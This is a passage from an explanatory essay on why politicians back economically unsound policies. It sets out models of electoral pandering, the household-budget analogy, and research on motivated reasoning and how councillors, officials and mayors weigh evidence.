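Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Shotts reached a similar conclusion in an earlier model, published in 2001. A newly elected leader can risk a good but unpopular policy because its benefits have time to appear before the next election, whereas a leader who faces voters next month cannot. Shotts suggests to Chipman that this helps explain why American politicians turn against free trade at election time. The pressure to choose popular policies is strongest in a close race. A politician who is far ahead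 can ignore it, and one who is far behind may gamble that voters will come to support an unpopular policy. However, an unpopular decision is not necessarily wise, since in some cases in the model a leader gains by choosing a policy that is both unpopular and bad.

News coverage that informs voters usually reduces pandering. Ashworth and Shotts found an exception when commentators are honest but fallible. A politician may then choose a popular policy over a good one for fear that commentators will wrongly condemn the good one.

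Politicians may also want to do some good. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) models an official who gets a satisfaction *G* from choosing the policy he or she prefers and a benefit *R* from each term in office. The official discounts future rewards by a factor β. If voters learn nothing about the policy's effects before the election, the official panders whenever β(*G* + *R*) is greater than *G*. With *G* = 10, *R* = 5 and β = 0.8, another term is worth 12 and the preferred policy 10, so the official panders. If today's decision is unusually important and choosing the preferred policy is worth 20, the official follows his or her own judgement and accepts the risk of defeat. The model predicts more pandering over an ordinary tariff than over whether to go to war.

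Maskin and Tirole then compare ways of making decisions. Suppose the popular policy has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and 70 per cent of officials want what is best for the public. Over two decisions, referendums produce 1.2 right choices on average, an official whom voters cannot remove makes 1.4, and a politician who panders before the election and acts freely after it makes 1.3. Whatever the percentages, such a politician never does better than both alternatives. But politicians who care less about office make about 1.44 right choices in this example, because they choose sincerely, which helps voters remove those with the wrong aims.

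Pandering can also make the evidence that politicians give each other less reliable. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* models legislators who each have some private information about which policy would work. Under certain conditions, they misrepresent that information to colleagues so that a popular policy will pass, because they want to be re-elected.

### Do-it-yourself economics

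All these models assume that the politician understands the policy better than the voters do. David Henderson had reason to doubt this. According to the IEA's obituary, he worked in the British Treasury and as chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation, and later headed the OECD's economics department. In his 1985 Reith Lectures on BBC radio, he described the "do-it-yourself economics" that he thought governments ran on.

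An article from the Hoover Institution, an American research institute, lists some of the beliefs of common-sense economics: public spending and exports are good because they create jobs, factories deserve more support than offices, cheap foreign goods threaten employment, and the government has a duty to act whenever something goes wrong. In his later essay for the Institute of Economic Affairs, Henderson added the habit of dividing goods into essential and non-essential and expecting ministers to secure the essential ones. He also described a belief that competition between firms in different countries is really competition between states. A minister who believes this will see a foreign firm's success as a national defeat that calls for a policy.

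Henderson thought politicians sincerely held these ideas, partly because senior judges and religious leaders, most of whom never have to win an election, expressed them with as much conviction. His clearest example was Australia's ban on iron-ore exports. He did not dismiss interest groups, but thought they succeeded mainly when other people already considered their aims fair or good for the country. On this view, a steel company that wants a tariff can easily persuade a minister who already counts imports as a loss.

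Henderson selected his cases, so we cannot infer from them how common sincere error is. Some do-it-yourself ideas can also be right in particular circumstances. For example, most of the Chicago panel favoured securing supplies of semiconductors, an essential good.

### Is a state like a household?

Politicians of many parties compare the state's budget to a family's. In his January 2010 State of the Union address, Barack Obama said families were tightening their belts and the federal government should do the same. The comparison is partly right. A state that borrows has to pay interest with money it could otherwise spend on schools, and lenders can lose confidence in a state as they can in a family. The comparison is most accurate for a state that borrows in a currency it cannot issue, as Greece did in euros.

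Comparing a government's budget to a family's fails mainly because a family's spending has almost no effect on its own income. A family that spends 200 a month more than it earns can close the gap by cutting its spending by 200. If a government with a deficit of 50 billion cuts spending by 50 billion, it also reduces the incomes of the people it used to pay, who then spend less themselves. Suppose that in a slump national income falls by 1.5 for every 1 that the government cuts, and that taxes take 40 per cent of income. Income falls by 75 billion and tax revenue by 30 billion, so the deficit shrinks by only 20 billion, not the 50 billion that the household comparison would predict by ignoring the lost revenue. In a boom, when people who lose work soon find more, income might fall by only 0.5 for every 1 cut, and the deficit would shrink by 40 billion.

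A state also has no retirement date by which it must repay. Suppose its debt and its national income are both 1,000 billion. If the interest rate is 2 per cent and income grows by 4 per cent, the debt rises to 1,020 billion and income to 1,040 billion. The government can borrow another 20 billion, and the debt will still equal one year's income. If the interest rate is 6 per cent instead, the government needs a surplus of 20 billion before interest to keep the debt equal to one year's income. So a state can run deficits indefinitely under some conditions but not others, and the comparison with a family does not show which conditions apply.

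Experiments show that information about public debt can change opinions. In *Beliefs about Public Debt and the Demand for Government Spending* (2022), Roth, Settele and Wohlfart told half of their American respondents how large the national debt was relative to the economy. Most people had underestimated it, and those who learned the true figure supported less government spending, though their views on taxes hardly changed. Barnes and Hicks's *Making Austerity Popular* (2018) reports a British experiment in which people's preferences about the deficit depended on how the researchers presented it.

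The household comparison seems much less powerful. Barnes and Hicks tested it in Britain for *Are Policy Analogies Persuasive?* (2022) and found no evidence that it changed what people wanted the government to do. People who already favoured cuts appear to have adopted the comparison to justify them. Politicians may do the same, so a minister's talk of household budgets is weak evidence of what they believe. Obama had signed a large stimulus act less than a year before that address, on the reasoning that a government should spend more when families spend less.

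### Telling pandering from sincere error

Politicians who pander should change their behaviour with electoral pressure, while those who are sincerely mistaken should act the same way even when nobody is watching. Earl Warren, the governor of California, is a well-documented case of pandering. Snyder reports that in 1950, during a difficult campaign, Warren proposed a loyalty oath for all state employees, seven months after denouncing a similar oath for university teachers. His later writings show that he expected his proposed oath to be ineffective and knew that it violated the spirit of the First Amendment. Such records of a politician's private views are rare, though this one does not concern economics.

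Canes-Wrone and Shotts studied 235 budget proposals that American presidents made between 1972 and 1999. According to Newswise, presidents followed public opinion most closely when re-election was near. They were most willing to take unpopular positions when their approval ratings were well above or below average. These findings match the models, but following public opinion is pandering only if the president thinks the public is wrong.

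Comparisons of elected and appointed officials have a similar weakness. Maskin and Tirole cite research showing that electricity is cheaper for households in American states that elect their regulators. Elected regulators may be pandering, since voters notice a low price at once and a lack of investment in power stations only years later, but they may also be working harder for consumers.

Votes on trade provide better evidence. American senators serve six-year terms, and a third of them face election every two years, so some senators voting on any trade bill are closer to an election than others. *Policymakers' Horizon and Trade Reforms* (Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi, 2014) found that senators in the last two years of their terms were less likely to support freer trade. The same senators voted differently at different points in their terms, but those who were retiring or held safe seats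 showed no such change. Sincere beliefs about trade would not change with the electoral calendar, so at least some of these senators were responding to the fear of defeat. But they may have feared local industries and donors as well as voters, and the result provides no evidence about senators who opposed freer trade throughout their careers.

What politicians say in private would be the best evidence of whether their errors are sincere. Researchers could compare ministers' speeches with internal papers that the ministers expected to stay unpublished for decades, or have legislators answer the survey questions on trade and prices anonymously. If politicians' private views were much closer to economists' views than their public speeches are, pandering would be the better explanation. If their private views matched the public's, elections could still matter, because voters may have chosen them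 for sharing those beliefs.

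## How do people come to favour studies that agree with them?

A minister who is sincerely mistaken about tariffs could read the research and change their mind. Whether that happens depends on which studies the minister looks for, how hard they check each one, and what they remember and repeat afterwards. Bias can enter at any of these stages, but the evidence is strongest for bias in how people check studies.

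### Looking, checking and remembering

*Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (Gerber and Green, 1999), a review of how voters learn, reports little support for the idea that people seek or avoid political information depending on whether they expect to agree with it. Much of the selection of evidence happens without the reader intending it. A liberal may live among liberals and seldom hear a conservative argument, or a reader may see only studies picked by someone who wants to persuade them.

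People can also bias a search through the question they ask. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, discuss the habit of looking for what one would expect to see if a belief were true, without asking whether one would also see it if the belief were false. Someone who thinks imports destroy jobs may look for factories that closed after imports rose, and will find some. But such factories would exist even if imports created as many jobs as they destroyed.

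Politics affects which figures people pick. Baekgaard, James and colleagues (2019), in *Citizens' Motivated Reasoning About Public Performance*, describe an earlier American study in which people chose indicators for judging Obamacare, the health insurance reform. Republicans picked less favourable indicators than Democrats, and the difference grew when the researchers first asked everyone about politics.

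People check an argument harder when it contradicts their own view. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. This can mislead a reader even if all their criticisms are correct. Suppose there are ten studies on each side of a question and each has one real flaw. A reader who checks all ten opposing studies but only two of the supporting ones will find ten flaws on one side and two on the other.

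People do not simply forget evidence they dislike. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, describes an experiment by Wyer and Frey in which some people learned that they had done badly on an intelligence test. These people later recalled more of the arguments in favour of such tests than people who had done well, perhaps because they had tried to refute those arguments. A minister may likewise remember an unwelcome study well, and repeat it to colleagues along with the reasons for ignoring it.

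### The death-penalty experiment

The best-known demonstration of biased assimilation is Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48. Half of these supported the death penalty and believed it deterred murder, and the other half opposed it and doubted that it did.

Each student read two studies that the psychologists had invented. One found that the death penalty deterred murder, and the other found that it did not. One study compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates in 14 states before and after they adopted it. The psychologists varied which method went with which result, so a preference for one method could not explain the students' ratings.

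The students first saw only a study's result and reported how it had changed their views. They then read about its method, some criticisms and the researchers' reply, rated the study, and again reported any change in their views. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reprints the average answers, all on scales from −8 to +8.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
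|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.7 |
| Reported change in belief that it deters | 1.4 | −1.8 |

Each group preferred the study that agreed with it, although the opponents had a low opinion of both. After reading the same two studies, each group also said that its views had become more extreme, which psychologists call attitude polarisation.

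Students answered quite differently after seeing only the results. Supporters who learned that a study had found no deterrence reported moving 0.7 points against the death penalty, and opponents who learned of the opposite result reported moving 0.4 points in favour. But after reading the details and criticisms, supporters reported that the study finding no deterrence had moved them 0.7 points *towards* the death penalty.

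### Reported and measured change

People can report that their views have changed when they have not. Suppose a student marks 6 on a seven-point scale of support before the experiment and 6 again afterwards. After finding fault with the study that contradicted their view, the student may feel more confident and report having moved two points in favour. Lord and colleagues relied on such reports instead of comparing the students' opinions before and after the experiment.

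Gerber and Green report that when Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) compared opinions before and after, they found polarisation in the changes people reported but not in their measured opinions. Guess and Coppock later repeated the original procedure online with 118 people, who showed the same bias in rating the studies and reported even larger changes of view, averaging 2.6 points for supporters and −3.1 for opponents. But Guess and Coppock write that no replication comparing opinions before and after has found polarisation. Gerber and Green looked at a wider range of experiments and found three in which measured opinions had moved apart, one of them with only 19 participants. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarisation does occur but is infrequent.

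The original experiment also had no comparison group, since everybody read one study on each side. Guess and Coppock therefore ran three experiments that randomly assigned people different evidence on gun control, the minimum wage or the death penalty. In the second, 1,169 Americans watched two short videos, most of them about whether to raise the federal minimum wage. Supporters of a higher minimum wage who saw two videos against it wanted the minimum set $1.70 lower than supporters who saw one video on each side did. Opponents who saw two videos in favour wanted it set about 60 cents higher than opponents who saw one of each, though chance could account for that difference.

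Across the three experiments, Guess and Coppock made 24 estimates of how evidence affected people who agreed with it, disagreed with it or stood in between. Opinion moved in the direction of the evidence in 23 of them, although only 11 were statistically significant. The issues people care about most may be exceptions. *Confronting Core Issues* used a language model to write arguments against each participant's own deeply held position, and found polarisation only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

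So people do grade a hostile study harshly, but they usually move a little towards it anyway.

### Building a case

According to Kunda's theory, people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and they adopt the conclusion only if they succeed. They search their memory for helpful facts and rules, such as the rule that small samples are unreliable. They do not notice that a different wish would have led them to different facts and rules, so they have an "illusion of objectivity". The Stanford students fit this description, because they accepted an unwelcome result until they had material for rejecting it.

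However, that experiment cannot show that wishes were responsible. Students who supported the death penalty also believed that it worked, so a study that contradicted this belief would have seemed implausible to them whatever they wanted to be true. Kunda accepts this and tried to separate wishes from beliefs in experiments on coffee. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably had the same prior beliefs about caffeine. In a later experiment, participants who were threatened by the evidence rated a study's methods lower than other participants did, but still recognised which parts were strong.

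A belief can have a similar effect even when people have no obvious wish for it to be true. Gerber and Green describe an experiment in which Koehler gave people opinions about fictitious scientific questions, then asked them to rate research on those questions. The participants rated studies that agreed with their new opinions as sounder, though they had nothing obvious to gain.

Some conditions reduce the bias. Kunda reports that people reason more carefully when they know, before seeing the evidence, that they will have to justify their judgements to others. Telling people to be accurate often fails. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued that people judge badly because they never consider possibilities at odds with their current beliefs, and that prompting them to do so should help.

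### When is it reasonable to doubt a surprising study?

Gerber and Green argue that much apparent bias is sensible. In their example, a dozen colleagues say that an employee is incompetent and a thirteenth says the opposite, so the manager may reasonably suspect that the thirteenth is a poor judge. Bayes' rule, the probability formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how far this argument holds.

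Suppose one reader, the believer, is 90 per cent sure that rent control reduces the supply of homes, and another, the doubter, puts the chance at 10 per cent. Both think that 80 per cent of studies are sound and always right, and that the rest are so flawed that their results are no better than a coin toss. A new study finds that rent control does not reduce supply.

To the believer, there are two possible explanations for this result. The study could be sound and rent control harmless to supply, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Alternatively, the study could be flawed and have produced this result by chance, with a probability of 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10. The total is 0.18, so the chance that the study is sound is now 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 44 per cent. Rent control can still reduce supply only if the study is flawed, and the believer thinks it does in 90 per cent of those cases. The probability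 that rent control reduces supply is therefore (0.9 × 0.10) ÷ 0.18, or 50 per cent.

| | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that rent control reduces supply, before the study | 90% | 10% |
| The same belief after the study | 50% | 1% |
| Trust in the study, before seeing its result | 80% | 80% |
| Trust in the study, after seeing its result | 44% | 88% |

The believer now trusts the study half as much as the doubter does. In a psychology experiment this would look like biased assimilation, even though both readers followed the same rule. Their views also moved in the same direction, and the gap between them shrank from 80 points to 49. This is why Gerber and Green accept that a reasonable person may find a study unconvincing, but still expect that person to move towards its finding.

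The believer has already used the prior belief to lower trust in the study. It would be a mistake to go back to 90 per cent and weigh the study again using the reduced trust of 44 per cent, because that counts the same prior twice. The belief would end up at 78 per cent instead of 50. If the believer kept repeating the calculation, the study would end up having no influence.

A more serious version of the mistake is to treat one's own low opinion of the study as further evidence for one's view. Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher who marks an unclear answer generously because the pupil is usually good. The teacher may be right to do so, but cannot then cite the high mark as further proof that the pupil is good. Lord and colleagues drew the same distinction about their students. The philosopher Karl Popper described a child to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained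 the case by his own theory without having seen the child. Adler said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as part of that experience too.

A prior belief can also justify suspecting a hidden flaw, such as an error in the data, but it does not justify judging the details a study reports differently depending on its result. Ten pairs of states are an equally small sample whichever way the result goes. The Stanford students who criticised sample size only in the study they disliked were going beyond what Bayes' rule permits.

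The defence also depends on how much the reader trusts studies to begin with. If nearly all studies of rent control were sound, a believer who assumed that a fifth were worthless would discount them too heavily. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models people who receive accurate evidence but do not fully trust it, and shows that under some conditions their existing beliefs grow stronger on average.

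Rabin and Schrag describe an experiment by Darley and Gross that is difficult to reconcile with the Bayesian defence. Darley and Gross told some students that a nine-year-old girl came from a well-off family and others that she came from a poor one. When students knew only her background, the two groups' average estimates of her reading level differed by 0.39 of a school grade. When they also watched a video of her answering questions, with mixed success, the gap was 0.96 of a grade. By the reasoning in the rent-control example, watching the same video should have narrowed the gap.

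Voters outside the laboratory look more reasonable. Gerber and Green compared yearly changes in how Democrats and Republicans rated the American president between the early 1950s and 1988. The two parties' ratings usually rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.77. This pattern counts against the idea that partisans ignore bad news about their own side, though it does not show that the news brought their opinions closer together.

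### How a false belief can survive unlimited evidence

Rabin and Schrag built a model to test whether enough research would eventually correct any mistake. In the model, a person starts with no opinion about which of two claims is true, then reads a series of studies, each with the same chance of being right. Once the person leans towards one claim, they misread some of the studies against it as supporting it. They never notice this, and otherwise follow Bayes' rule.

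Suppose each study has a 75 per cent chance of being right, and a person misreads half of the studies that contradict their current view as supporting it. If they believe a false claim, 25 per cent of studies will really support it and they will misread another 37.5 per cent as support. So 62.5 per cent of the research appears to confirm the false belief, and the more they read, the more confident they are likely to become.

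A quarter of people start on the wrong side because the first study they read is misleading. Of these, 60 per cent will at some point have seen as many studies against their view as for it, and so return to having no opinion. The other 40 per cent, or 10 per cent of everyone, never do. Some of those who return to having no opinion go wrong later, which brings the total to about 13 per cent. These people become certain of the false claim even though three-quarters of an endless supply of studies contradict it.

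If people misread fewer than a third of contrary studies of this quality, they always come to believe the true claim eventually. Errors are more likely to last when the evidence is weaker. When studies are right only 60 per cent of the time and people misread half of the contrary ones, about 34 per cent end up certain of the false claim. This matters in economics because many disputed questions have only noisy evidence.

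Guess and Coppock's experiments are compatible with the model, even though people in them moved towards evidence they disliked. If people misread more than half of the studies against them, one-sided evidence should on average have pushed them the other way. But misreading four in ten would fit the results, and by Rabin and Schrag's formula about 7 per cent of people would still end up certain of the false claim when studies are 75 per cent accurate. However, the model leaves out other people, who can point out a misreading.

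### Does skill with numbers make bias worse?

If people reject evidence by arguing against it, those who argue well might be the most biased. Dan Kahan, who studies how group loyalties affect beliefs about facts, argues in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that people's wishes can influence their careful analysis as well as their gut reactions. Kahan and colleagues tested this with tables of figures that are easy to misread. The example here poses the same problem with invented numbers.

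| | Crime fell | Crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned carrying guns | 150 | 50 |
| Cities that did not | 42 | 8 |

Crime fell in 75 per cent of cities with a ban and 84 per cent of cities without, so the table is evidence against the ban. But the ban seems to work if you look only at the number of cities with one where crime fell, which is 150. Numerate people who oppose gun control will dislike that first impression, check the proportions and find the right answer. Equally numerate supporters may be satisfied with it and stop there. People who cannot work out the proportions will get the answer wrong whatever their politics, so the gap between the parties would be wider among numerate people.

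*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) summarises an experiment by Kahan and colleagues in which Democrats were more likely to read a table correctly when it showed that a gun ban reduced crime, and Republicans when it showed the opposite. But Persson and colleagues had already repeated the experiment, registering their methods and predictions in advance, and found no evidence that numeracy strengthened the bias.

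In October 2020, Maguire and colleagues gave 1,500 Americans the same kind of table, using made-up figures about lockdowns, face masks, a COVID-19 vaccine and the drug hydroxychloroquine. They expected Democrats and Republicans to do better when the right answer suited their party. The parties did about equally well on every table, and numeracy made no difference to bias. Participants tended to answer according to what they already believed about the treatment or policy.

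This result has its own limits. The researchers excluded about a third of their recruits, mostly for failing attention checks, and careless readers may be more partisan. Party positions were also less clear than on guns. For example, Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president, had publicly doubted a vaccine approved under Donald Trump.

Better evidence supports the simpler claim that political preferences affect how people read a table. In Sweden, people who were more open to the outside world read a table more accurately when it showed that immigration reduced crime, and more nationally minded people did so when it showed the reverse. In Denmark, where researchers have also tested politicians, people tended to think their preferred kind of hospital, public or private, had performed better, whatever the table showed. In new experiments in Denmark and the United States,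 Baekgaard and colleagues found that asking about politics beforehand strengthened such biases and asking about health needs weakened them, though the results were mixed.

The claim that skill with numbers makes bias worse is therefore plausible but poorly supported. A numerate partisan could use the skill in this way, but neither the direct replication nor the COVID-19 experiment found that numerate people are generally more biased than others.

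## Do politicians and officials weigh evidence any better?

Politicians and officials might read evidence more carefully than the public does, because they handle figures regularly and their mistakes affect everyone else. But they also tend to hold stronger political views, which could make them more biased. Several of the direct tests come from Denmark, where 98 municipal councils run services such as schools and care for the elderly, and councillors regularly decide whether to contract these services out to private firms.

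### Danish councillors and a table of figures

In November 2014 Baekgaard and colleagues invited all 2,445 Danish councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. The councillors first said how far they preferred public or private providers. Later they saw made-up satisfaction figures for two schools or two road-maintenance suppliers and had to say which did better. As in the gun-control experiment, they had to work out proportions to find the answer. One school satisfied 84 per cent of parents and the other 75 per cent, so only one answer was right. Some councillors saw the providers labelled A and B, while others saw them labelled public and private.

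With neutral labels, 73 to 77 per cent of councillors answered correctly, and their politics made no difference. With the real labels, accuracy depended on whether they liked the result. Among councillors with the strongest views, an estimated 84 to 98 per cent read the table correctly when their preferred kind of provider did better, but only 38 to 61 per cent did when the other kind did better, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

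When 1,006 ordinary Danes took the same survey two years later, they were clearly biased about schools but not about roads. The differences between them and the councillors were small enough to be due to chance. Two of the researchers point out in Good Authority that poor numeracy does not explain the errors, because the results with neutral labels show that councillors could read such figures when they had no strong view. Some councillors may have answered from what they already believed about public and private schools, although they were told to use the table. They also faced no penalty for a wrong answer and could not reply "don't know".

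Another experiment tested whether more evidence would help. Councillors saw one, three or five sets of figures on recovery after surgery, and the same provider did better in every set. When that provider was private, the gap in accuracy between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 points with one set to 50 with five. Good Authority concludes that the politicians relied more on their prior attitudes as the amount of evidence increased.

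That conclusion is too strong. The gap grew mainly because councillors who liked the result read it more accurately when they had more evidence, improving from about 77 to 92 per cent. Extra evidence did not help those who disliked the result, but there is little sign that it made them worse. The growth in the gap was statistically clear only with five sets of figures and only when the private provider did better.

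### Having to justify an answer

Kunda reported that people reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgements. Politicians constantly have to justify theirs in committees and interviews, so public scrutiny should make them less biased. Researchers tested this idea on 889 Danish councillors and 2,109 citizens, using a similar table about care for the elderly. They told some participants beforehand that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who thought the other provider was better. The table below shows the estimated share of correct answers among people with the strongest views.

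| | Figures contradict their view | Figures fit their view | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 |
| Councillors who had to justify | 44% | 98% | 54 |
| Citizens, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 |
| Citizens who had to justify | 47% | 81% | 34 |

Having to justify their answers made councillors more biased and seems to have made citizens less biased. The effect on citizens could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects is statistically significant. When neither group had to justify their answers, councillors looked less biased than citizens, but that difference was not statistically significant.

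Lack of effort does not explain the councillors' result. In a related experiment, 718 councillors clicked on boxes to reveal facts about two schools. Those who had to justify their answer looked at the facts for 29.3 seconds, compared with 24.3 seconds for the others. They may have spent the extra time looking for ways to defend the answer they wanted.

Politicians may learn this habit in office. The requirement increased bias only among councillors who had served for at least five years, and had no effect on those elected the year before. The experienced councillors cited the satisfaction figures when these suited them, and otherwise more often brought up local conditions, such as how well educated the staff were. Politicians who change position risk looking inconsistent, so part of what they learn in the job is to defend a fixed view. But the researchers did not design the experiment to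 test this explanation, and councillors who survive several elections may have differed from the others to begin with.

### Officials and the minimum wage

Ministers depend on officials to turn research into advice, and codes of conduct usually require those officials to be impartial. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) reports a survey of 2,878 staff at the World Bank and the Department for International Development, which ran British foreign aid at the time. Of these, 2,689 answered a question based on one table of figures.

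In one version, 223 of 298 patients who used a new skin cream got better, as did 107 of 128 who did not use it. The cream's users did worse, with 75 per cent improving compared with 84 per cent of the others. In a second version, the same figures described places that had or had not raised their minimum wage, and the staff had to say whether the incomes of the poorest 40 per cent rose or fell. For half of each group, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer. Sixty-five per cent of the staff answered correctly about skin cream and 45 per cent about the minimum wage, which is worse than guessing.

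Political views had some influence. Staff placed themselves on a ten-point scale from wanting more equal incomes to wanting larger differences. When the table showed that a higher minimum wage reduced poor people's incomes, those most in favour of equality were 6.3 percentage points less likely to read it correctly than those in the middle. When it showed the opposite, those most in favour of inequality were 7.2 percentage points less likely to do so. These views made no difference to answers about skin cream.

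But these effects are too small to explain most of the 20-point drop. Only 48 per cent of staff answered correctly when the table showed incomes falling. Extending the researchers' estimates to staff at the far end of the scale, whose views fitted that result best, gives about 55 per cent. When the same figures showed a rash getting worse, 72 per cent answered correctly. Even staff who should have welcomed the result therefore did worse on the minimum wage. That question was also longer and more complicated, involving a decentralisation reform and mobile capital, so confusion may explain part of the drop.

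Discussion may help. At a retreat, 81 of the department's economists took the test alone in the morning and in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy rose by 12 per cent, though by then they had already seen the problem.

Talking in pairs did not help with another common mistake, which is letting the wording of a choice affect the decision. In the main survey, Banuri and colleagues asked staff to choose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One would certainly save 4,000, and the other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saved nobody. Only 22 per cent chose the gamble, but 65 per cent did when the question described how many people would die under each treatment. The first wording did not say that everyone else would die, so the two versions were not quite equivalent. The wording of a briefing can apparently change the advice based on it,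 even among people who write briefings for a living.

### Good news and imprecise results

Officials who read a table correctly must still decide how far the result should change their minds. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, some by video and the rest at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, saw invented results from two studies, and then revised their probabilities.

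Vivalt and Coville randomly showed people results that were better or worse than they had expected, and measured how much weight they gave them. The weight is the share of the gap between a person's expectation and the result that they close. A person who expects a gain of 2 percentage points, sees a result of 4 and then expects 3 has given the result a weight of 0.5. In the broader sample, the weight was about 0.17 higher for good news than for bad. Someone who gave bad news a weight of 0.40 and good news 0.57 would lower their estimate by 0.8 points after a result 2 points below expectations, but raise it by 1.14 after one 2 points above. A mixed set of studies would then leave them too hopeful. In a narrower sample, which left out people who moved the wrong way or too far, the difference was only 0.08 and could be due to chance.

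The participants also distinguished less than Bayes' rule requires between studies with wide and narrow confidence intervals, though again the result was significant in only some of the tests. A confidence interval is the range of effects that a study's data leave reasonably plausible, so a wide one should persuade people less. Vivalt and Coville simulated the combined effect of both biases after six typical studies. Participants would expect a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 for an unbiased reader with the same starting beliefs, and would be about a third too confident in their estimate.

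Policymakers, aid staff and researchers did not differ significantly in these biases. Beforehand, however, policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more confident in their expectations, although they knew less about the programmes.

Better presentation might help. In another experiment, online workers valued precise results more accurately when they saw the number of people studied instead of a confidence interval. Training may also help. According to VoxDev's *Training policymakers in econometrics*, teaching deputy ministers in Pakistan the statistical methods economists use to identify causes made them seek out and respond to causal evidence more.

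Officials also differ over which evidence deserves weight. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) found that policymakers would accept a programme with an estimated effect on enrolment 5.4 points smaller if a local expert recommended it. Few programmes have effects that large. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred large studies from places like their own, but did not prefer experiments to observational studies, even though experiments can more easily separate cause from coincidence. Wanting local evidence is reasonable, since a programme may work differently elsewhere, but one expert's opinion seems a weak reason to give up so much estimated benefit.

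### Brazilian mayors who wanted to know

The most encouraging evidence comes from Brazil. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, to predict how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. The researchers gave each official 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and let them trade some to learn what a study had found. The officials offered 45 tickets on average, worth roughly $36, and 9 per cent more for large studies than for small ones. Because the tickets were a gift, this does not show that mayors would spend public money on research.

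Officials who learned a result gave it about a third of the weight and their own prediction about two-thirds. About 28 per cent did not change their prediction at all. They were no more willing to accept results that fitted their earlier views, and they gave good and bad news about the same weight. This last finding differs from Vivalt and Coville's, but the margins of error overlap, so the two studies may not conflict. In both, participants paid too little attention to precision. One of the Brazilian team's studies had about eleven times as many participants as another, so by the team's calculation it deserved about eleven times as much weight relative to prior belief, but the officials gave it only 1.8 times as much.

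The researchers then tested whether evidence changes policy. At a convention of 1,818 mayors, they invited 881, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session describing trials in which letters reminding people to pay their taxes had worked. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. When interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32 per cent of those whose mayors had not been invited used some kind of reminder. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10 percentage points.

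Few randomised tests have shown research changing policy, but this estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about zero to 21 points. Most of the invited mayors did not attend, so the invitation itself raised use of the reminder letters by only about 4 points. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the session may have worked by telling mayors that the letters existed, or by recommending them. A recommendation without any evidence might have worked as well. The researchers chose the letters partly because they were cheap, easy to send and not obviously controversial.

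### What governments do with their own trials

American cities are a useful comparison because they ran the trials themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials of "nudges", small changes to official messages meant to alter people's behaviour, in 30 cities. The cities later adopted the tested message in 27 per cent of cases, and the strength of the evidence was a poor predictor of which ones. *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* (Collins, 2024) notes that they adopted 25 per cent of the messages with a negative estimated effect. The comparison is rough because there were so few trials, but a city that paid close attention to results should have dropped nearly all of those messages.

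The best predictor was whether the trial had changed a letter or message that the city already sent. Staff can easily put new wording into next year's letter, but somebody has to take charge of an entirely new one. Cost does not seem to be the reason, because DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. Experts and practitioners who predicted the results expected the evidence to matter more.

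Follow-up can matter more than research findings even when a government has already chosen its policy. In *Research Information and the Last-Mile*, Agte, Morales and colleagues report a field experiment they ran while the Dominican Republic was expanding an education programme nationally. Extra follow-up telephone calls significantly increased adoption, but sharing the research behind the programme did not, perhaps because these officials needed reminding more than persuading.

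A government may also adopt a weakly supported programme because it wants something the trial did not emphasise. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) examined schemes in Japan that reward physical activity with donations to charity. When policymakers chose between hypothetical schemes, they valued other outcomes as well as the extra steps people walked. So an official who picks a scheme with a small effect on walking has not necessarily misread the evidence.

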